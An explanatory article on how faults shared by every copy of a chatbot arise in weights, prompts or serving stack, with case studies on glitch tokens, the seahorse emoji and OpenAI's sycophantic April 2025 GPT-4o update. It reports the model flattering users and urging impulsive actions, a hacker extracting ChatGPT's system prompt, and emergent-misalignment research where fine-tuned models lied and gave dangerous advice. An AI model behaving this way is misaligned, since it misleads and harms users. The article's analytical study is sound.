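# Where a Chatbot Failure Shared by Every Copy Comes From: Weights, Instructions or Serving Stack

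## What the copies of a chatbot share, and where a fault can enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers typed messages using a large language model. The core of the model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and the model uses them to calculate probabilities for what comes next in any stretch of text. The company that runs the chatbot, its operator, loads the same weights onto many machines, each of which handles many conversations at once. A copy, or instance, is one running process or conversation that uses these weights.

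A chatbot can run as a very large number of copies. *Scaling ChatGPT*, Gergely's newsletter article on how OpenAI's engineers kept up with demand for ChatGPT, reports that it had more than 100 million weekly users a year after its launch. At that scale, a single mistake can turn up in millions of conversations on the same day. The copies share instructions and a good deal of the software and hardware between the user and the model, as well as weights, so the mistake could be in any of these. The same issue would arise if anyone ran many copies of a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular scanned brain closely enough to act as that person would.

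### The path of a request

Some products use a prompt rewriter, often a second language model, to alter the user's words before the main model gets them. If someone asks an image tool for "a dog on a beach", the rewriter might add a breed, a time of day and a camera angle. Every request to the product passes through the same rewriter with the same instructions, and only the typed words differ.

The operator then puts a system prompt, a standing text that instructs the model, before the conversation. Anthropic starts every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps with such a text, according to its *System prompts* page. The text supplies recent information, such as which models the company currently offers, and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls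 the model. The apps also use more than one version. The published text covers some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use texts that Anthropic does not publish. So fewer copies may share a system prompt than share the weights. The same goes for settings, the default values sent with a request, such as the maximum length of an answer.

Next, a program called a tokenizer cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Every copy uses the same vocabulary, which developers set before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

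Up to this point, two users of the same product who type the same words would have the same input. A router then picks a server for each request, and the two requests may go to different servers. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes a large deployment as many serving instances behind one shared routing layer. The routing rules are usually simple. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of serving, lists two typical ones, sending each request to the shortest queue and taking the servers in turn. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which walks through the code of a widely used open serving program as it stood in August 2025, gives an exact rule: the router multiplies the number of requests waiting at each server by four, adds the number already running, and chooses the server with the lowest total. A server with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so it loses to one with none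 waiting and fifteen running, which scores 15. Which server a user gets therefore depends largely on when the request happens to arrive.

The servers may also differ. Evan Morikawa, who led the engineering group that built ChatGPT, told Gergely that his team took GPUs (the chips that do the multiplying) wherever it could find them and soon had clusters in many regions. Anthropic sells access to Claude through several platforms, and its *Release notes* for November 2026 list one new feature as available on its own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some deployments also split a single request between two pools of machines. One pool does prefill, which processes the whole input at once, and the other does decoding, which produces the answer token by token.

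On the chosen server, low-level programs called kernels multiply the numbers that represent the input by the weights. Each kernel carries out one mathematical operation on a chip. The weights are the same everywhere, but a kernel for one type of chip may not run on another, so copies on different chips may not share the same kernels. To keep the chips busy, the server processes each user's request in a batch with other users' requests. The batch changes at every step as requests arrive, grow and finish, as *LLM-Emu* (2026) explains.

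Conversations on the same server can also share intermediate results, which the server keeps for text it has already processed. In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, a later request that opens with the same text can reuse these results in blocks of 16 tokens. A long system prompt is an obvious candidate for reuse. Conversations would then start from the same stored numbers as well as the same words, and a wrong number would affect every conversation that reused it.

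### How the next token comes out

The multiplication ends in one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $t$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

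Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other temperatures leave the order alone and change the gaps:

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
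| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so sampling code handles that setting separately and takes the most probable token.

Otherwise the sampling code draws a token at random, usually after removing the least likely ones. Top-k selection keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 in the example at temperature 1, the code removes C and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1, so A gets 0.665/0.910, or about 0.731, and B gets about 0.269. Top-p selection keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, A alone is not enough at 0.665, but A and B together reach 0.910, so the code removes C. With p = 0.95, it keeps all three.

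Samplers cut off unlikely tokens because a vocabulary has a long tail of them. Holtzman and colleagues found that drawing from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text. They attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. If the tail holds 5 per cent of the probability at each step, for example, a 200-token answer will contain about ten tokens from it. Always taking the most likely token made GPT-2 repeat itself. The researchers preferred top-p to top-k because a fixed k keeps too few tokens where many continuations are reasonable and too many where only one or two are. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, and its tail may have been worse than a current model's, but top-p stayed in use. Amazon's documentation for Claude models, *Request and Response*, lists a default top-p of 0.999, which cuts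 only the last thousandth of the probability.

Developers who call a model through an API have long been able to set these values themselves, so one customer's copies might run at a different temperature from another's. Anthropic now returns an error if a developer using Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. This removes one difference between copies of those models, so a bad default would affect all of them.

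The copies still differ in their random draws. The code can generate a random number between 0 and 1, then pick A if the number is below 0.665, B if it is from 0.665 up to 0.910, and C otherwise. Two copies with the same input and the same probabilities can therefore pick different tokens. The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit. A different draw early on changes the input for every later token, so it can lead to a quite different answer.

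### Rounding

Even at temperature zero, where no token is drawn at random, identical inputs often give different answers because computers round numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits (zeros and ones), so it can hold only certain values and rounds everything else to the nearest one. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 take half the memory, which makes serving cheaper, but the values they can hold lie further apart. After 1, the next value in BF16 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats store as 1.

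Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Another of their examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to the next available value, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. GPUs split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size.

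Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size affect a model's answers. They ran four small open models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the twelve combinations of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That set is small, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. In one run, the model gave "know" a 49.75 per cent probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so the two answers differed from that word on.

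*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces the same effect in five open models, from small rounding errors on the chip to a change in the top token. Weights can also be stored in fewer than 16 bits. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), a post on serving a large open model, reports that some of the model's weights use a 4-bit format, which can represent only sixteen different values.

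Two healthy servers can give different answers to the same question, and both answers may be good. This makes faults harder to find, because an engineer who sees two servers answer differently can't conclude from that alone that one of them is broken.

### Why every conversation starts from the same state

The weights change during training but not during ordinary use. According to Gordic, vLLM loads the weights once when it starts and switches the model into inference mode, in which it computes answers without training. The loop that produces tokens does not write to the weights.

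A chatbot appears to remember earlier messages in a conversation because they are included in the text the model receives. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the entire conversation with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the program sends only new messages, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Some chatbots also carry notes from earlier conversations into later ones, and the model receives these as text too.

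So a user who talks a chatbot out of an error has corrected one conversation. The next person to ask gets the same weights and instructions as before, and the error with them. The fault will not wear off with use, and it will not get worse with use either. It stays until the operator changes something. (Operators may train a later version on stored conversations, but that produces new weights, which they then have to put into service.)

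### Six origins, and how far each one reaches

A shared fault can originate at six places along this path. Two of them, pretraining and fine-tuning updates, concern the weights. A fine-tuning update is a new version of the weights that developers make by further training, either on examples or on reward signals, which are scores used to make high-scoring answers more likely. The other four places lie outside the weights.

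| Origin | What goes wrong | What shares the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The first stage of training leaves a gap or an odd association in the weights | Every copy of the model, and often later versions that build on it |
| Fine-tuning update | Further training moves the model's behaviour in an unwanted direction | Every copy that runs the new version |
| System prompt and settings | The operator's standing text or default values lead to bad answers | Every conversation that uses that text or those values |
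| Prompt rewriter | The rewriter changes requests in ways that users did not ask for | Every request that passes through it |
| Routing and sampling code | Requests go to the wrong servers, or the code picks tokens badly | Requests on the affected servers or code path |
| Hardware kernels | A low-level program returns wrong numbers | Requests on the chips or configurations that use it |

The reach of a fault is the share of copies or requests in which it shows. A fault in the weights or system prompt can have total reach, because every copy of the product uses them. But if the weights handle one rare word badly, the flaw is present in every copy and shows only in conversations where that word comes up. A fault in the serving stack (the software and hardware that run the weights for users) may affect only some requests, such as those handled by one pool of servers or one type of chip.

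A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach most users. Suppose a faulty pool handles 10 per cent of requests and the router assigns each request independently. A person who sends twenty requests has about an 88 per cent chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of meeting the fault at least once. If the router instead keeps each person on the same pool, only 10 per cent of people meet the fault, but they meet it on every request. User complaints would look quite different in the two cases.

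Engineers can rarely tell where a fault came from by the symptom alone. A nonsense word in an answer could appear because the weights gave it a high probability, a kernel computed the probability wrongly, or the sampling code picked a token it should have excluded. Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one layer at a time. If the nonsense persists when the same weights get the same input on different hardware with different serving code, the weights or the input are the likely cause. If it goes away when they remove the system prompt, the prompt contributed to it.

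### Three questions for every case

The time a fault takes to spread is measured from when the changed weights, text or code first serve real users to when the fault reaches its largest share of requests. A flaw from pretraining hardly spreads in this sense, because it is present at release, though it may be a long time before anyone types the words that trigger it.

Tests before release might catch the fault, as might the operator's monitoring, employees who use the product, or members of the public who post screenshots. It matters how long detection took and what sign revealed the fault, because some faults produce obvious gibberish while others produce fluent answers that are only a little worse than they should be.

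The simplest way for an operator to reverse a fault is a rollback, which puts an earlier version of the weights, text or code back into service. This only works if an earlier version lacks the fault, and for a flaw that dates from pretraining there may be no such version.

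## A fault from pretraining: tokens and symbols the model never learned properly

The best-documented flaws from pretraining are glitch tokens, entries in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in the text it learned from. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), two researchers on the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, found them by accident early that year. They were grouping the tokens of early GPT models by meaning, and the same few odd strings kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. They found little about these strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

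ChatGPT offered no control over temperature, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to an older model, GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta, and set the temperature to zero. It gave stranger replies, including claims not to have heard the question, some other word spelled out letter by letter, and insults. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors caused the switching, since probably none of the possible replies was clearly more likely than the others.

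To find the rest of these tokens, the researchers asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to copy 374 of them correctly. About 241 of the 374 were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", and the other 133 or so were the truly odd tokens.

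### How a vocabulary comes to hold untrained tokens

A program builds the vocabulary from a sample of text, usually by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. A string that is common in the sample therefore gets its own token. The intermediate strings stay in the vocabulary too, so " TheNitrome" is a token as well as " TheNitromeFan", although it rarely occurs without "Fan" after it.

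Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the token list from raw web pages and then trained the models on a more carefully selected set. Readers who commented on the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames would be very common in raw Reddit data, but a filter that dropped comments with no real text would remove nearly all of them. One commenter thought the counting threads could also explain why ChatGPT read some usernames as numbers. If so, a few of those threads probably did get into the training text, and these tokens are better described as "under-trained" than "untrained".

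A model's weights include a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which represents the token to the layers that follow. Training adjusts this row mainly when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the row keeps its random starting values, or drifts towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. When someone types the token, the later layers receive an input unlike anything they processed in training.

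### Finding them in the weights

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, and the results need a lot of sorting. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look at the embeddings first. Many models have separate embeddings for reading a token and for producing it. For these models, they identify likely poorly learned tokens by the length (norm) of the input embedding alone, since weight decay pulls the embedding of an unused token towards zero.

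Other models use the same rows for both jobs, and there the length is less useful. At each training step, the model lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get similar adjustments, so their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that they know to be unused, then measure how far each other row points away from that average:

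$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|t_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{i \in t_{\text{ref}}} E_i \qquad\qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|E_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Here $t_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of known unused tokens, $E_i$ is the output row of token $i$, and $C_i$ is the cosine distance between that row and the average row of the unused tokens. If the average is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) points the same way and has a distance of 0, while the row (4, −3) is at a right angle to it and has a distance of 1. Tokens with lower distances are more suspect.

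The indicator only ranks tokens, so the researchers then test the most suspect 2 per cent. They use repetitive prompts that would make almost any normal token the obvious next one, and they confirm a candidate if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 per cent. They checked this shortcut on OLMo, an open model with public training data. When they tested nearly every token, they confirmed 191, of which 175 were on the 2 per cent shortlist. The indicators also correlated with how often each token had occurred in OLMo's training text.

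Every model they examined had some bad tokens:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |

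The counts support the explanation that Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively proposed. GPT-J uses GPT-2's token list but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many bad tokens as GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed bad token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its token list from the dataset they trained it on, and it has only ten bad tokens. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX list but was trained on other text, and it has more than 170. Several bad tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, come from a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be.

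The numbers from these older models don't carry over to current ones, whose token lists and training text differ. A later review in the comments on the original post judged that the failure had mostly or entirely gone from newer versions. That may be true of the 2023 tokens, but Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o, which came with a new and larger token list, had bad tokens of its own, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. They could not inspect GPT-4o's weights, so they picked suspects from its published token list and asked the model to repeat them.

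### The emoji that does not exist

The seahorse failure of autumn 2025 is roughly the reverse of a glitch-token failure, in which the model never learned what a symbol means. The phrase "seahorse emoji" has a clear meaning, but there is no symbol for it because Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included one.

SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a hobby test built in response to a post on X, dates that post to 6 September 2025. The post showed ChatGPT getting the seahorse emoji question wrong, and others soon got similar results. In one exchange GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse, rejected each one, then settled on a jellyfish and rejected that too. Claude 4 tried a unicorn and an octopus, then correctly said that there was no seahorse emoji. When the user asked if it was sure, it reversed its answer and produced a wave and a seal.

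Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, looked inside the model in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the numbers at an earlier layer. The result is the token that would come out if the model stopped there, so a researcher can follow an answer as it forms from layer to layer. The account that emerges goes like this:

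1. The question makes "yes" a likely answer, and after "yes, here it is" the likely next thing is the emoji itself.
2. The middle layers combine "seahorse" and "emoji" into one internal vector, just as they would combine "horse" and "emoji" for a horse.
3. The output step compares this vector with the row of every token in the vocabulary and gives the closest match the highest score. For a horse there is a good match. For a seahorse there is none, so a neighbour such as a fish or a horse wins.
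4. The wrong emoji is now part of the text that the model processes next. A fish after the words "here is the seahorse emoji" makes a correction likely, and the correction leads to another attempt, which fails in the same way.

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang, who gives the same explanation of the third step. In a toy example, the internal vector has three numbers, which stand for "from the sea", "horse-like" and "emoji". Its value is (1, 1, 2), with the last number larger because the sentence calls for an emoji. The output step scores each candidate by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the internal vector and adding the products. A seahorse emoji, (1, 1, 1), would score 4. The horse emoji, (0, 1, 1), and the fish emoji, (1, 0, 1), score 3 each, and the plain word "seahorse", (1, 1, 0), scores 2. The seahorse emoji isn't on the list,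 so the horse and the fish tie, and a small change in the text decides between them. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, without such neat labels.

The logit lens is imprecise because it assumes that the middle layers encode tokens in much the same way as the last one. But the account fits what users saw, including the drift from one sea creature or horse to another. Futurism, a technology news site, blamed ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That might explain the first "yes", but it is a poor explanation for ten lines of failed corrections, which users don't want to hear.

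The reason the models first say "yes" is less certain. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two guesses from Vogel. The models may have learned the mistake from the writing of the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may have generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode, as people may have done too. Someone did formally propose a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018. Under either guess, pretraining is the likely origin. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots don't share weights, system prompts or servers, but their training text must overlap a great deal, and they all use the same set of emoji.

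The fault also depends on how the model runs. One user reported that ChatGPT's slower reasoning mode worked on the question for nearly two minutes and then answered correctly that there is no seahorse emoji. This is a single anecdote, but it makes sense if the model can make and correct its false starts in hidden reasoning before it answers.

### Present from the first day, and hard to take back

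Both faults were in every copy from release, but hardly anyone types " SolidGoldMagikarp" until a post about it circulates, and then thousands do. Complaints would jump, and an engineer might look for a recent change to the system when there hadn't been one.

A fault like this can go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-2 came out in 2019 with the token list that GPT-3 later reused, so the bad tokens had been public for about four years when Rumbelow and Watkins documented the failure. Developers can now find most of them before release. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for under-trained tokens after small test runs, when the list is still easy to fix. No similar check exists for the seahorse, because there is no list of the symbols a model might wrongly expect to exist, so developers would have to think to ask about it.

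OpenAI seems to have acted quickly in 2023, but it is unclear what it did. On 14 February Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched", while davinci-instruct still gave strange replies in OpenAI's playground, a test page for developers. They did not explain the apparent patch, which could have been a filter on incoming text, new weights or a different token list. ChatGPT's replies had been changing even before the note. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", a couple of weeks later as "406", and then stalled at the opening quotation mark.

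A rollback would not have helped, because no earlier version of these models had learned the tokens. A new token list needs new embeddings and a lot of further training, so in practice it tends to arrive with the next model. Building on the old weights carries the fault along. Rakuten 7B extends a Mistral model with Japanese tokens and more pretraining, and Land and Bartolo found that it still fails on an unassigned Unicode character that Mistral's own models can't produce either. Some of its new tokens were under-trained as well. (Habits from later training can be inherited too, as with the goblins of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.)

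Until there is a new model, operators can filter known bad tokens out of the input, as Land and Bartolo suggest for deployed systems. Filtering would do little for the seahorse emoji, because the question contains only ordinary words. Further training with reinforcement learning could help there, because it scores the model's own answers and can penalise failed attempts at an emoji, which pretraining on other people's text never does.

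Engineers can also edit the weights directly. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* on four of Google's open Gemma 4 models, which tend to get stuck when they write long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for the rest. The paper does not establish whether pretraining or later training caused the problem, but all four models had it, so the researchers had no unaffected version to revert to.

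One remedy they tested was a penalty in the sampling code that lowers the score of tokens the model has already used. A strong penalty reduced the loops but also broke answers that need repetition. In the E4B model, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with worsening syntax, and a standard refusal came out as "I cannot help with thus".

Changing a few of the model's internal units, called neurons, worked better. The edits ranged from two neurons in E2B to 1,062 in the largest model. They reduced loops from 46 in 384 answers to 12 on prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, with no detectable loss on general benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for the 26B model, one of the four, because random edits of the same size did about as well. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer answers, the two larger models often failed in a new way, going back over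 facts they could not recall and correcting themselves without reaching an answer.

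## A fine-tuning update: the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days users were complaining that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave a much fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it admitted that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

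Glitch tokens had been in the weights from the start, but the flattery arrived with an update, so OpenAI could go back to earlier weights.

### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's own answers on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI also has to decide how much each signal counts towards the total score.

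Engineers often test many small changes separately, then merge them into one new model. The April update included changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

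Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, the candid reply wins. Suppose two engineers then each propose moving 20 per cent of the total weight from the main reward to user approval. With either change alone, the candid reply still wins, by 0.72 to 0.58, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem. With both, the main reward has 60 per cent of the weight and the flattering reply wins, by 0.66 to 0.64. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's account gives no real ones.

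OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's notes from earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the checks missed it

Before release, the new model went through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version.

Offline evaluations run a model on prepared sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm done by malicious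 users, which does not include excessive praise for an ordinary user's business plan.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company A/B tested a handful of candidate models. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. This was weak evidence that the model was sound, because the test and the new reward both measured what users liked, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both.

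The hands-on testers came closest to catching the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the second suggests a clearer warning.

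OpenAI chose good metrics over the unease of a few experts. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called this the biggest miss of the affair. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process; Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

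### Rollout and rollback

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's release note, which BGR quoted, mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It did not mention the thumbs reward. OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update because it had expected it to be fairly subtle.

Users noticed the flattery almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable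 and avoid new faults.

The update took about a day to reach all of its intended users. OpenAI made its first repair, a change to the system prompt, about three days after the rollout began, and finished the rollback about two days after that. A system prompt is only text, so OpenAI could change it for everyone much faster than it could swap the weights on its servers.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described GG on 27 March as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", with better coding and instruction-following. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose gains like these by going back further. Some of the trouble also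 predates HH. In March, Altman and other executives were receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in service for only about five days, so it can't account for all of these cases, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how many involved it.

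### The leaked system prompts

A different explanation spread during the rollback. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt both before and after the change, and on 29 April Willison published a comparison of the two. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Readers could reasonably conclude that the first instruction had caused the problem and that OpenAI had fixed it by removing that instruction.

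OpenAI's timeline shows why the comparison can't establish this. The prompt changed on Sunday night as part of the repair, and the weights changed over the next two days. The service went through four combinations:

| | Prompt with the "vibe" line | Prompt that warns against flattery |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | Before the update | After the rollback |
| April weights | From the update until late Sunday | From late Sunday until the rollback |

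Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes Pliny's second prompt as the one in use after the rollback. If so, the comparison runs diagonally across the table, from bottom left to top right, and both the weights and the prompt differ. If Pliny captured the prompt earlier, while the April weights were still running, only the prompt differs. But the new prompt both dropped the "vibe" line and added an explicit warning against flattery. Such a warning could reduce flattery whatever its cause.

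The most useful comparison is down the left-hand column, where the prompt keeps the "vibe" line and the weights change. Other observers told Willison that the line had been in the prompt since long before the new model. If they were right, ChatGPT flattered people much less with the same line before the update, so the line alone can't explain the increase. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback, and Willison added this correction to his post.

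The line may still have made things worse, if the April weights responded to it more strongly than the March weights did. Only OpenAI could test this, because it alone has the April weights and would need to run them with neither the line nor a warning in its place. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and has not published a test that removes the merged changes one at a time. On present evidence, though, training is much more likely to be the origin of the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also told Goldman that the root of the problem was how hard it is to train a model to hold exactly the values its developers want.

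### How far a narrow fine-tune can shift a model

Flattery was close to what the thumbs reward encouraged, but other experiments have found much larger gaps between what a model learns in training and how it then behaves. In the best-known one, published in 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in their tests of two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

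Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any of these fields, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

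They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, which is closer to what happened in April. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers instead of showing it examples of bad ones, and it too became misaligned on unrelated questions. Because a reward is a single score and carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suspected that it was bringing out something already in the model.

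To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found the features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is usually active on dialogue from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kind who would give it and who also behaves badly on other subjects.

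Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a healthy model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the fault comes from both pretraining, which creates the features, and fine-tuning, which brings them out.

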